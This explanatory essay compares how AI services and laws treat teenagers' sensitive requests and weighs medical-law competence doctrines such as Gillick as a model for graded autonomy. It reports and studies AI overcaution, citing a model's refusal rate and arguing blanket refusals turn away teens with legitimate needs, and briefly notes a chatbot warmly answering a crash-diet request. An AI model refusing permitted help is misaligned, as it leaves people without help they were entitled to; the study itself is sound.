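# Graded autonomy for teenagers in AI refusal and helpfulness policies

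## The question, and how AI services treat users under 18 today

Under a policy of graded autonomy, an AI system gives teenagers more freedom in steps, as they get older or show evidence of understanding. Most services today apply one set of limits to everyone under 18 and lift them all at that age. Graded autonomy matters mainly for sensitive requests, such as questions about sex, drugs, dieting or self-harm, because the same answer can help one user and harm another. Medicine has long had a similar practice. In England and some parts of North America, a minor who understands a particular treatment well enough may consent to it without a parent's permission. Could a similar test decide how much a chatbot tells a 15-year-old?

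An assistant that receives a sensitive request from a teenager can refuse, usually with an apology and perhaps a helpline number, or it can give the answer an adult would get. Safe completion falls between the two, and means giving only the safe part of the answer. A system's latitude is how far it goes along this range from refusal to a full answer. Three cases show why no single level of latitude suits every teenager.

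A 15-year-old asks how to get emergency contraception without a parent knowing. The medicine works better the sooner she takes it, so a refusal that delays her by a day does some harm.

Gilmour and Toseeb's *We can't stop teens asking AI about body image* describes how Gilmour, a clinical psychologist, posed as a 14-year-old girl who wanted to lose 10 kg in two weeks. The AI's first reply was warm and included a yellow heart.

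A 17-year-old wants help with a short story in which a character dies by suicide. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), says ChatGPT should help an adult with nearly the same request.

For the story, a safe completion might develop the character, the family and the aftermath but keep the method vague. For the dieter, it might include an explanation of why nobody can safely lose that much weight in two weeks and a question about why they want to, but no meal plan. The contraception case is more awkward because the girl asked how to keep the matter from a parent, which a cautious designer would leave out.

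A chatbot that rarely gives harmful answers can look very safe while still refusing many requests. *CR4T* (2026), a proposal for rewriting chatbot answers to suit adolescents, includes baseline counts for several models. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 95 of 513 prompts (18.5 per cent) and gave unsafe answers to 4 (0.8 per cent). It is a small, older model, so these figures are weak evidence about the leading services of late 2026.

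Many young people have access to an AI they could ask. Gilmour and Toseeb cite data from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which suggest that around 80 per cent of 17-to-19-year-olds and 40 per cent of 7-to-12-year-olds use generative AI in some form. The rate for 13-to-16-year-olds probably falls between those figures or close to them. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. She offers this as evidence of educational use, but "information" is a broad category that would presumably include a question about the morning-after pill.

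Gilmour and Toseeb also suggest that a teenager might put such a question to a chatbot because it has what Gilmour calls low expressed emotion, meaning it does not react with alarm or start a referral. If they are right, a refusal turns away someone who may have chosen the chatbot because the only other people to ask were worried adults.

### OpenAI: one set of rules from 13 to 17

The companies' current rules are mostly status tests. A status test depends on a fact about the person, nearly always age, regardless of what that person can understand.

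Altman explained OpenAI's reasoning in September 2025, naming three principles that he thought were in conflict: privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers. The company would give adults as much freedom as it could without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. For teenagers, it would rank safety above both privacy and freedom. That ranking affects requests for help with fiction. By default, Altman wrote, ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult who is writing fiction that depicts one. With users under 18, OpenAI would train it to avoid discussing suicide or self-harm "even in a creative writing setting". He added that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, failing that, the authorities in a case of imminent harm.

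A writer who turns 18 gets a different answer on her birthday than she got the night before, even though her story and her reasons for writing it are the same. Every status test produces some result like this. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the cutoff protects the people below it.

OpenAI turned the ranking into written rules in December 2025, when it added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) the company makes four commitments:

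- to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals;
- to promote real-world support, by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources;
- to treat teenagers like teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults;
- to be transparent, by setting clear expectations.

The company also says the model should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, explicit or graphic material, drugs and dangerous stunts, eating disorders and body image, and requests to help keep unsafe behaviour secret. In these conversations, teenagers should get stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to find help offline. If the risk is imminent, the model should urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

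Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports that the model should prioritise protection over the user's autonomy when a safety risk appears. It should also avoid advice that helps a teenager hide risky behaviour from caregivers. These limits still apply when the user calls a request fictional, historical or educational. OpenAI's examples of requests to refuse include romantic roleplay and extreme changes of appearance. A wish to lose 10 kg in two weeks is similar to the second example.

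How these rules apply to the 15-year-old is less clear. Emergency contraception reduces a risk, but the sex that came before it might count as risky behaviour, and helping her keep the pill private could then look like helping her hide that behaviour. Neither the commitments nor the list of areas settles this, so two conscientious people could train a model in opposite directions and both believe they had followed the principles.

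The teen rules are also less flexible than the rest of the document. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI accepts that its defaults will not work for all users and contexts, and lets users or developers override some of them. O'Leary describes the teen protections as part of the baseline experience and says that users cannot switch them off.

OpenAI showed an early draft to the American Psychological Association (APA). In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers "to take a more protective approach for younger users". He may have meant only that minors need more protection than adults. If he also meant that 13-year-olds need more protection than 17-year-olds, then a single age band from 13 to 17 falls short of his advice.

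### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought its rules and features for teenagers together under the name ChatGPT for Teens. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI infers age from signals such as how a person uses the service, and Fortune (2026) notes that it does not verify age. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the children's media group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky point out that the teen version is a mode of the ordinary product and not a separate app. They support distinct experiences for minors in principle, but they ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or give a false age, since age-based rules can't help users whose age the company has wrong.

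Many of the new features concern schoolwork. Study Mode takes a student through a problem with guiding questions, and a homework reminder steers a teenager who seems to want a shortcut back towards it. Parents or teenagers can set hours when Study Mode is on by default. This is already a kind of intermediate latitude: the teenager who asks for an answer gets help in working it out. (Without such a design, models may lean the other way. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that they offered teenage personas steps to attempt independently less often than adult personas, by 27 percentage points.)

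The August revision of the Under-18 Principles deals largely with how ChatGPT may present itself to teenagers. OpenAI had already blocked romantic and sexualised roleplay. The revision adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The announcement has less new material on what ChatGPT may tell a teenager. OpenAI promises safeguards in higher-risk areas including self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and explicit content, but does not announce different rules for different ages within the under-18 group.

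Parental controls can lead ChatGPT to treat two 16-year-olds differently. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation, which either can send. The teenager can later break the link, but OpenAI says it then notifies the parent. Through a linked account, a parent can set quiet hours and switch off voice mode, image generation or memory. When the controls first came out in 2025, linking also reduced a teenager's exposure to viral challenges, roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a parent could turn those content protections off, but the teenager could not. A teenager can therefore get more latitude, but this depends on the parent's judgement and not on the teenager's understanding.

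Linking does not let parents read the chats. Consumer Reports notes one exception, for a message that triggers a safety notification. OpenAI sends these in limited high-risk situations, and in August it added notifications about eating disorders while limiting what it shares. A linked parent could probably learn about the 14-year-old's crash diet if the system took it for an eating disorder, but would probably not learn about the 15-year-old's question unless something else in the conversation triggered a notification.

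OpenAI trusts teenagers considerably more with health data. According to its comparison of adult and teen accounts, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible US teenagers can connect Apple Health data and their medical records to ChatGPT. The feature is on by default, and a linked parent can turn it off. Some healthcare providers do not support access for teenagers or require a parent's permission first, so providers' rules for minors already determine, to a small extent, what a chatbot can do for teenagers.

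### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sets its threshold at 18, but it bars younger users from its own consumer services, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. Its *Usage Policy* defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of jurisdiction.

A 16-year-old can still use Claude through another company's product. Developers who let minors interact with Anthropic's models must follow extra guidelines, which cover possible measures such as age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and compliance with regulations. Developers control their own product's design and content, as Anthropic points out, so the latitude a teenager gets from Claude must depend partly on who built the app.

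Some of Anthropic's limits apply regardless of age. The company bars all users from soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm and from requesting methods of food restriction or purging, and it prohibits sexually explicit content. An adult who asked for help with extreme restriction should therefore meet a limit too, so the age line matters less to the 14-year-old's request than one might expect. The rule on medical advice also depends on the request rather than the user's age. A qualified person must review an individual recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, but general information about how a treatment works is exempt. An explanation of emergency contraception would seem to be permitted without review, but advice to a particular girl about whether to take it would not.

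Meta adopted its rules for teenagers under pressure. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that in 2025 the company announced "temporary" measures and promised further controls. It would train its models to avoid conversations with minors that included sexual flirtation or described self-harm, and it would keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual roleplay. Meta also removed statements from its internal "Content Risk Standards" that had permitted romantic interactions with children. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions an August 2026 court order from New Mexico requiring Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections that involve chatbots.

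### Age lines in American law

California has gone furthest. Its first law, SB 243 of 2025, requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for suicidal ideation and self-harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises the law as also requiring operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. The legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions behind the bill abhorrent. He objected that the bill could amount to a ban, and that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it.

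The compromise was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 in a package of 13 bills. Another measure in the package, which uses a different age, bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 addictive feeds or autoplay, even with a parent's consent, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

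Adam's Law (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) covers companion chatbots and defines a child as anyone under 18. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, publish a child safety policy, and maintain a crisis protocol. Independent auditors will check compliance. An operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. To determine ages, it relies first on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, under which parents enter a child's age when they set up a device and the device maker passes an age bracket to apps. The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* reports that there are four brackets, although two would be enough to separate adults from minors.

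The drafters of Adam's Law did in fact use a second line, at 16, for two purposes.

| Rule for companion chatbots | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory across conversations | Off unless a parent turns it on | May be on by default if the operator has effective guardrails |
| Parent's power to disable access | Operator must provide it | Operator need not provide it |
| Time limits (one hour per session, two hours a day) | Apply unless a parent changes them | Apply unless a parent changes them |
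| Limits on what the chatbot may say | Full set | Full set |

This is a modest form of graded autonomy. It applies to features and parental power, while the limits on content are the same at 13 as at 17. The only minors the drafters treat separately are emancipated youth, whose parents do not count as parents under the law. This exception also depends on legal status.

The limits on content are looser than OpenAI's own rules. An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from *encouraging* a child to self-harm, use narcotics or alcohol, or eat in a way that clinical standards define as disordered. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a regulated medical device. It also must not simulate romantic interest, claim to be conscious, or discourage the child from taking a health concern to a professional or an appropriate adult.

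A chatbot that gave a 14-year-old a crash diet would probably violate Adam's Law. A short story in which a character dies does not necessarily encourage anyone to do anything. Giving a girl directions to a pharmacy does not discourage her from talking to her mother, although advising her against it would violate the law. A company could probably give older teenagers more latitude on fiction or contraception without breaking the law. It might still hesitate, because a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue the operator, and a refusal is easier to defend in court than a judgement call.

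Other American proposals range from a ban to parental controls. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) mentions a Senate bill from late 2025 that would ban chatbots for minors. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and push notifications. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary still described an absence of federal action. The states were more active, and in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots.

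Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and opposes most of the popular measures, including age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans for minors. She objects that legislators copied these from social media policy, where they cut children off from the benefits without targeting the risks. She proposes that device makers offer a "child flag" that parents switch on once, and that most of the tailoring be left to parents, since families and children differ. Those differences are a good argument against a uniform rule, but relying on parents does less for the 15-year-old, who does not want hers involved.

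### The British line and the Oxford objection

On 15 June 2026, UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that the government intended to ban under-16s from social media sites and to restrict "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or roleplay, to people aged 18 and over. The most direct criticism of the chatbot restriction is *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, by Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues at Oxford.

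Reinecke and colleagues start from an inconsistency. A 16-year-old in the UK may consent to sex and to medical treatment. Under the plan, a 17-year-old could lawfully have sex with another person but could not roleplay a romance with a chatbot. They see no conclusive evidence that the chatbot is riskier than what the law already allows at that age. They suspect that the government reasoned by analogy with pornography, which the Online Safety Act already keeps from under-18s, but they leave open whether the analogy holds. They ask the government to explain why it chose this cut-off and what evidence supports it.

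Reinecke and colleagues call the minimum age of 18 "a reasonable step", so they are not asking the government to drop it. The inconsistency alone would not show that the age limit is wrong. A government could reply that a commercial product built to hold a user's attention differs from a partner of the same age, and that thin evidence about a new technology is a reason to start cautiously. That reply may well be correct, but the government would have to state it and then test it. Without a stated reason, nobody can tell when the age limit should change.

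They also doubt that the line targets the right harm. Their evidence comes from an advisory group of people aged 16 to 24, who worked with them as co-researchers. The group regarded AI romance as potentially harmful but unlikely in their own lives or those of their peers. Its members worried more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers that merely sound expert, and losing skills through habitual use. Many said they turned to AI because it felt lower-stakes than talking to teachers, parents or clinicians, which fits what Gilmour and Toseeb suggest about the appeal of a listener who does not react. These views come from an advisory group rather than a survey, and people who volunteer to discuss AI risks may be less exposed to some of those risks than a lonely 14-year-old is. Still, they are some evidence that a ban on romance would miss much of what teenagers use chatbots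 for.

Reinecke and colleagues would restrict human-like and engagement-maximising design in AI systems used by under-16s, whether or not romance is involved, and would include young people in development and safety testing. Although they criticise age lines, their design restrictions depend on one. An age line is easy to state, the same for everyone, and hard to argue with. A rule that doesn't use age would need another criterion to serve the same purpose.

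Their complaint about unexplained cut-offs suggests competence as a possible replacement for the line at 18, or at least as a way to refine what happens below it. They write that such thresholds risk treating young people as objects of protection and not as agents "whose competence and perspectives deserve serious weight". In medical law, competence is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A 15-year-old may be competent to decide about emergency contraception but not about something else, and a 14-year-old with a severe eating disorder may not be competent to make the decision she most wants to make.

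## Competence in the law of medical consent

A doctor who examines or operates on a patient without valid consent may be committing an assault, even if the treatment is good. Adults consent for themselves and parents consent for small children, but for a long time English law had no settled answer for the years in between. The Family Law Reform Act 1969 made a patient's consent to medical treatment as effective as an adult's from the age of 16, but it left open whether a younger patient could ever give valid consent. If under-16s could not consent, a doctor who examined a 15-year-old and put her on the pill without asking her parents was taking a legal risk, even if she understood everything he told her.

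### The Gillick case

The case that settled the question arose from advice to doctors on family planning for young people, which the Department of Health and Social Security revised in December 1980. Doctors were to try to persuade a girl under 16 to involve a parent, and to assume that it would be "most unusual" to advise her on contraception without a parent's consent. But the department also worried that some girls would not seek advice at all if doctors gave up confidentiality for this age group. It concluded that in exceptional cases the decision to prescribe was a matter for the doctor's clinical judgement.

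Victoria Gillick had four daughters under 16, and later a fifth. In March 1981 she wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give any of her daughters contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment without her consent. An administrator replied that treatment was up to the doctor. In August 1982 she asked the court to declare the guidance unlawful. Nobody suggested that any of her daughters was about to ask for the pill, so the judges had to decide the question in principle.

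Gillick lost in the High Court, won unanimously in the Court of Appeal, and lost three to two in the House of Lords (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985). Five of the nine judges who heard the case agreed with her.

Her lawyers made three arguments, any one of which would have been enough to win the case. They said that a girl under 16 could not consent to contraceptive treatment, that treating her without her parents' agreement infringed the parents' rights, and that the doctor would be helping a man to commit a crime, since it was an offence for him to have sex with a girl under 16.

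Lord Fraser found that nothing in the statutes compelled him to say an under-16 could never consent to medical treatment. He thought it "verging on the absurd" to say that a boy of 15 could not authorise a doctor to set his broken arm.

He held that parental rights exist for the child's benefit, not the parent's. He adopted an earlier judge's description of parental authority as a "dwindling right" that begins as control and ends as little more than advice. He observed that most wise parents relax their control gradually and that it would be unrealistic for the courts to ignore this.

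The criminal argument failed because it depended on the doctor's intent, and a doctor who honestly acted for the girl's health was unlikely to be an accomplice. Lord Bridge added that Parliament had made the man's conduct a crime to protect girls from its consequences, above all pregnancy. If the threat of prosecution would not prevent the sex, he could not see how preventing the pregnancy was against public policy.

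Lord Scarman's speech contains the test that lawyers now call Gillick competence. A parent's right to decide on treatment for a child under 16 ends when the child has "a sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what is proposed. Whether a particular child has reached that point is a question of fact. For contraception, he set quite a high standard. The girl had to understand the doctor's advice and be mature enough to appreciate the moral and family questions (especially her relationship with her parents), the long-term emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of sex at her age, which contraception reduces but does not remove.

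Lord Fraser approached the same problem from the doctor's side. The doctor may go ahead without the parents' consent, or even their knowledge, if he is satisfied of five things:

1. The girl will understand his advice.
2. He cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let him tell them, that she is seeking contraceptive advice.
3. She is very likely to begin or continue having sex with or without contraception.
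4. Without the advice or treatment, her physical or mental health, or both, will probably suffer.
5. Her best interests require him to give the advice, the treatment or both without her parents' consent.

Only the first of these conditions concerns competence. The second requires the doctor to try something else first, and the rest are judgements about what will happen to the girl and what would be good for her. A girl could understand contraception and still not qualify, for example because she had no plans to have sex. The third condition also fits emergency contraception awkwardly, because the sex has already happened. A doctor seeing the 15-year-old who wants the morning-after pill would presumably put most weight on the fourth and fifth.

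The objections raised in the dissents have lasted. Lord Brandon thought that contraception for under-16s was contrary to public policy even with a parent's consent, and that a girl who said she would have sex anyway should be told, "Wait till you are 16." Lord Templeman was less absolute. He accepted that an intelligent 15-year-old could consent to having her tonsils removed and that a doctor could give her confidential advice about contraception, but not that the doctor could examine her and prescribe it. One of his reasons was that the doctor at a family planning clinic "only knows that which the girl chooses to tell him". A chatbot is in a worse position because it cannot see her and may not know her age.

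### Properties of Gillick competence

Competence is specific to a decision because some decisions require a patient to understand much more than others. Consenting to treatment for a broken arm requires much less understanding than Lord Scarman's list requires for contraception. Even Lord Templeman, who dissented, accepted this part of the reasoning, as his example of the tonsils shows.

Competence can also change over time, so a girl who cannot weigh up a treatment in March may be able to by September. But in *Re R* (1991), the Court of Appeal refused to treat the lucid days of a 15-year-old with intermittent psychosis as proof of competence. Lord Donaldson regarded Gillick competence as a stage of development, which a child does not gain and lose from week to week, so one sensible conversation is limited evidence of it.

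The clinician ordinarily judges competence. Critics of the majority in 1985 said that this left the law in the hands of doctors. Lord Scarman more or less agreed, but replied that doctors were highly trained and bound by a strict ethical code, and that a doctor who abused the power would face severe penalties. Lord Fraser likewise expected the professional body to discipline any doctor who disregarded parents whenever it was convenient. They accepted this discretion because an identifiable person exercised it and could lose a career over it. No individual is accountable in quite the same way when a model answers a teenager, though a company can be fined or sued.

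A clinician can also help a child to become competent. A law report by ICLR (2020) summarises the High Court's view in *Bell v Tavistock*, a case about puberty blockers, that clinicians should work with young patients to help them reach competence where possible. The law firm Capsticks notes in *Gillick competence: Learning from Bell v Tavistock and Portman* that not every under-16 can reach it for every treatment. A doctor who meets a confused 14-year-old should therefore explain the treatment again, perhaps in another way or on another day, before concluding that she cannot decide. A chatbot may be better suited to this than to any other part of the doctor's role, because it can repeat an explanation as often as needed.

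This gives doctors little procedure for assessing competence. The closest thing to a procedure comes from a 2017 case in which a mother who was herself a child wanted to consent to her baby's adoption. Mr Justice Cobb said that she should be able to understand the decision and how others would carry it out, understand what would follow if she did not go ahead, retain the information long enough to decide, weigh it and reach a decision, and communicate that decision. He took these criteria from the law on adults' mental capacity. They are easier to check than Lord Scarman's "sufficient maturity", but they arguably leave out part of what Scarman meant.

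### Confidentiality: the Axon case

Twenty years after Gillick, another mother, Sue Axon, tried to narrow the ruling. She challenged the Department of Health's 2004 guidance on contraception, sexually transmitted infections and abortion. She argued that doctors owed under-16s no duty of confidence on these matters, and so must not advise or treat them without their parents' knowledge unless telling the parents might damage the child's health. Failing that, she wanted the rule to apply at least to abortion.

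In the High Court's *Axon* judgment (2006), Mr Justice Silber saw a conflict between two principles. The first is that a competent young person is entitled to make decisions about her own health and to keep them private, even from her parents. The second is that a parent is responsible for the child's health and moral welfare, and a parent cannot advise a daughter about something they haven't been told. He said more than once that young people should talk to their parents and that parents are nearly always the best judges of a child's welfare.

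He still dismissed the claim. The evidence persuaded him that some young people would not seek advice without a promise of confidentiality. He described this as a realistic prospect and gave no measured rate, so we cannot tell from the judgment how many would stay away. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Region: Europe*, he also held that the guidance did not breach the parents' right to respect for family life, and that any interference with that right could be justified.

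The conditions he set in *R (Axon) v SSH*, which Mental Health Law Online summarises, follow Lord Fraser's closely, with two changes. The young person must now understand "all aspects" of the advice, which sounds stricter than before. The condition about being very likely to have sex applies only to contraception and sexually transmitted infections, since it would make no sense for abortion.

Community Care's *Mother loses high court battle over confidentiality* (2006) quotes Caroline Flint, then public health minister, as saying that confidentiality is not absolute when a professional believes a young person faces a sufficiently serious risk. This is broadly similar to ChatGPT's safety notifications to linked parents, except that a doctor must first try to persuade the girl to tell her parents herself.

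### Bell v Tavistock and the attempt to add ages

The test is much harder to apply to puberty blockers. In the High Court case *Quincy Bell and A v Tavistock and Portman NHS Trust* (2020), the claimants challenged the practice of giving these drugs to children with gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between a person's sex and perceived identity. Bell had taken blockers at 16, gone on to hormones and surgery, and come to regret it. The other claimant was the mother of a child on the waiting list. They argued that nobody under 18 could validly consent to the drugs, so a court should have to approve every case.

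The judges rejected that argument, but they listed eight things that a child under 16 would have to understand, including the possible loss of fertility, the effect on future relationships, the uncertainty of the evidence, and the "fact" that the vast majority of patients on blockers go on to cross-sex hormones. They said that a child of 13 or under was highly unlikely ever to be competent to consent, and that they were very doubtful about 14- and 15-year-olds. They suggested that clinicians go to court if in doubt, even for patients of 16 and 17.

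*A backwards-step for Gillick*, a July 2021 article in the *Medical Law Review*, warned that the High Court's ruling might signal a wider retreat from Gillick. Two months later, in *Bell v Tavistock* (2021), the Court of Appeal removed most of the cause for worry. It set aside the list and held that the High Court should not have given its guidance, including the conclusions about age.

The Court of Appeal objected partly to the list's content. Lord Scarman had named areas for a doctor to explore with a girl, whereas the High Court had named conclusions for the patient to accept, some of them disputed. For example, the list said that the vast majority of patients went on to take hormones, but the clinic's own evidence was only that more than half did. Even a high figure might only mean that clinicians had selected patients well. The Court of Appeal also thought the list came close to "a checklist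 or script" that clinicians would have to follow indefinitely, even as the science changed.

The judges held that a court could not generalise about what people of 13 or 15 can understand when it had no particular child before it. They said Gillick had left it to clinicians to judge competence, and nothing about puberty blockers justified a different approach. They pointed out that contraception for under-16s had once been just as controversial. They also noted that professional regulators, inspectors and the risk of a lawsuit kept the clinicians careful. Inspectors had criticised the clinic's handling of consent earlier that year.

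The High Court's approach would appeal to a company writing rules for a chatbot, because engineers can implement a list of facts and a presumption for each age. The reversal doesn't show that such rules are bad policy. Much of the reasoning was about what judges should leave to doctors, and Lord Scarman had said that if the law needed rigid age limits, Parliament should draw them after considering all the relevant factors. Ministers did something similar in 2024, when they restricted new prescriptions of puberty blockers for gender dysphoria to patients over 18, with an exception for research. This replaced the assessment of each patient's competence with an age test.

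Only the reversal's warning about disputed facts carries over to chatbots. A chatbot that required a teenager to agree with a contested statement before answering her would be testing whether she agrees rather than whether she understands.

### How far the English test reaches

People have used the phrase "Gillick competent" for many kinds of decisions, and in July 2025 the Court of Appeal set out the limits of its legal force in *Re S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana)*. Parents who feared that their son was drifting into gang life had taken him to Ghana and left him at a boarding school. The boy, who was 14 by the time of the appeal, found solicitors in London and sued to come home. Everyone agreed that he was Gillick competent, and his lawyers argued that a court could therefore override his wishes only for clear and compelling reasons.

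The judges disagreed, although he won his appeal on other grounds. They held that Gillick has legal effect only for consent to medical treatment. In other contexts, the phrase is only "a convenient label" for a young person mature enough to form a view. That view should count for more than a younger child's, sometimes much more, but it is not decisive.

In *Gillick competence – researchers need to recalibrate*, Cardiff University psychologist Lewis explains that many researchers had assumed a competent 15-year-old could agree to take part in a study without a parent's consent. He thinks they can no longer rely on that assumption in England and Wales, though Scottish statute recognises the consent of an under-16 who understands what is involved.

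Gillick does not give a 15-year-old a right to an answer from a chatbot or require a company to assess her. Anyone who proposes a Gillick test for AI is borrowing an idea from medical law and has to defend it on its merits.

### Mature minors in North America

Courts in Canada and some American states have a similar rule, the mature minor doctrine. The English test is partly Canadian, because Lord Scarman relied on a 1970 Ontario judgment that a young patient who fully appreciates the nature and consequences of a treatment can consent to it. The age of majority in Ontario was then 21.

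The leading Canadian case is *A.C. v Manitoba*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. A.C., a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Crohn's disease, refused a blood transfusion when she began to bleed internally. Psychiatrists found that she understood her illness and what could happen if she refused. Manitoba's child welfare law allowed a court to order treatment for a patient under 16 if it was in her best interests, but normally let patients 16 and over decide for themselves. A judge ordered the transfusion, and she recovered. She then challenged the law as arbitrary because it gave a mature 14-year-old no chance to prove that she was as capable as a 16-year-old.

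The court upheld the law by six to one, but changed how it was interpreted. Justice Abella wrote that a judge could not work out a young person's best interests without considering her maturity, and that the more mature she was, the more weight her views should carry. The age threshold stayed at 16, but judges had to assess the competence of patients younger than that. Justice Binnie dissented because he thought this did not go far enough. In his view, if A.C. was mature, the state had no good reason to decide for her.

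The majority also admitted that there is no simple way to tell whether an adolescent's choice is mature and independent. It suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether her views are stable and reflect her core values, whether her illness or emotional state is affecting her judgement, how her family and social ties bear on the choice, and what the adults who know her say. A hospital can find out most of this in a few days, but a chatbot would struggle with nearly all of it. Consulting the adults who know her would also mean contacting the people a teenager may be avoiding.

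In the United States the doctrine varies by state. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted it in *Cardwell v Bechtol* (1987), after a 17-year-old girl saw an osteopath about her back without telling her parents. The court applied an old common-law scheme, the Rule of Sevens. Under the age of 7, a child has no capacity. The law presumes that a child lacks capacity from 7 to 14 and has it from 14, but evidence about the individual can rebut either presumption. The rule is an early design for graded autonomy because age sets the starting point without deciding the case. Tennessee's legislators have since narrowed the doctrine, beginning with vaccination in 2023.

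### Consent by topic

Most American teenagers who see a doctor alone rely on state statutes that let minors consent to specific services. These typically include testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and in many states also contraception, pregnancy care, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Some statutes set a minimum age, often 12 or 14.

These are status tests tied to a topic. The clinician still has to explain the treatment, but does not have to decide whether the patient is unusually mature. Legislators adopted them largely for public health reasons, fearing that a teenager with gonorrhoea who needed a parent's signature would go untreated and infect others. The same argument about deterrence later persuaded Mr Justice Silber.

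In California, a 12-year-old may consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection, but a parent must normally consent to the setting of her broken arm. Lord Fraser, by contrast, used setting a broken arm as an example of a decision so easy that a teenager could obviously make it. California's rule would be hard to defend if only competence mattered, but it makes sense as a judgement about which services teenagers will go without if their parents have to know.

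OpenAI's rules for teenagers also work by topic, but drugs are among the subjects they treat with extra care, while many legislatures let teenagers get help with drug problems on their own. The two approaches are compatible, since getting treatment is different from using drugs. But a system that detects only the topic will miss that difference, and it may be most guarded with the teenagers legislators most wanted to reach.

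The big practical advantage of a topic rule for AI is that nobody has to assess anyone's competence. It is probably the easiest of these legal models to copy and the least like Gillick.

### Criticisms of the test

The oldest complaint is that the test is vague. In the Court of Appeal in 1984, Lord Justice Parker preferred a fixed age because he found it "singularly unattractive and impracticable" to ask, for every child and every matter, whether the child understood enough. Lord Scarman conceded the uncertainty but thought it necessary to keep the law in line with experience. He argued that growing up is continuous and that a fixed line is sure to cause injustice and damage to health in some cases.

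I think that is a good answer for a consulting room, where a trained person applies the standard to a patient she can question. It is weaker where the same vague standard has to produce consistent answers for millions of people.

The test is also vague because the majority's two main speeches point to different standards. Lord Fraser mostly asked whether the patient could understand the advice and express a wish. Lord Scarman also wanted maturity, so much that the family lawyer Andrew Bainham later suggested many adults might fail. Two careful doctors could follow different speeches and reach opposite conclusions about the same girl. It would be hard to say which of them was wrong, since researchers have no agreed standard for checking even the formal instruments that measure competence.

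The courts have applied the test unevenly too. A competent minor can accept treatment, but judges have kept the power to override a refusal. In *Adolescent autonomy revisited* (2016), Brierley and Larcher of Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children in London argue that the law has drifted away from practice as a result. Clinicians increasingly involve young patients in decisions and encourage them to choose freely, while the courts treat everyone under 18 as a child with limited rights to refuse. Brierley and Larcher want a review of law and policy, so that clinicians know in advance when society expects them to override a young person's choice. They do not ask for complete autonomy, which they think is arguably inconsistent with the protection society owes to children. Their request for a review applies at least as well to chatbots, because a teenager who carefully explains her situation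 and is still denied help will reasonably wonder why she was asked.

Bart, Hall and Gillam (2024), who work on children's bioethics in Melbourne, make a different objection in *Gillick competence: an inadequate guide to the ethics of involving adolescents in decision-making*. They argue that people expect too much of the test. Gillick settles who has the final say, but having the final say is only one of many ways for an adolescent to take part in a decision, and in most adolescent healthcare nobody disputes who has it. A 13-year-old may want to know what is wrong with her, choose the order in which things happen, or be asked her opinion. Gillick offers no guidance on any of that. Bart and colleagues think relying on it too heavily can even reduce involvement, if clinicians treat a finding that a patient is not competent as a reason to stop consulting her.

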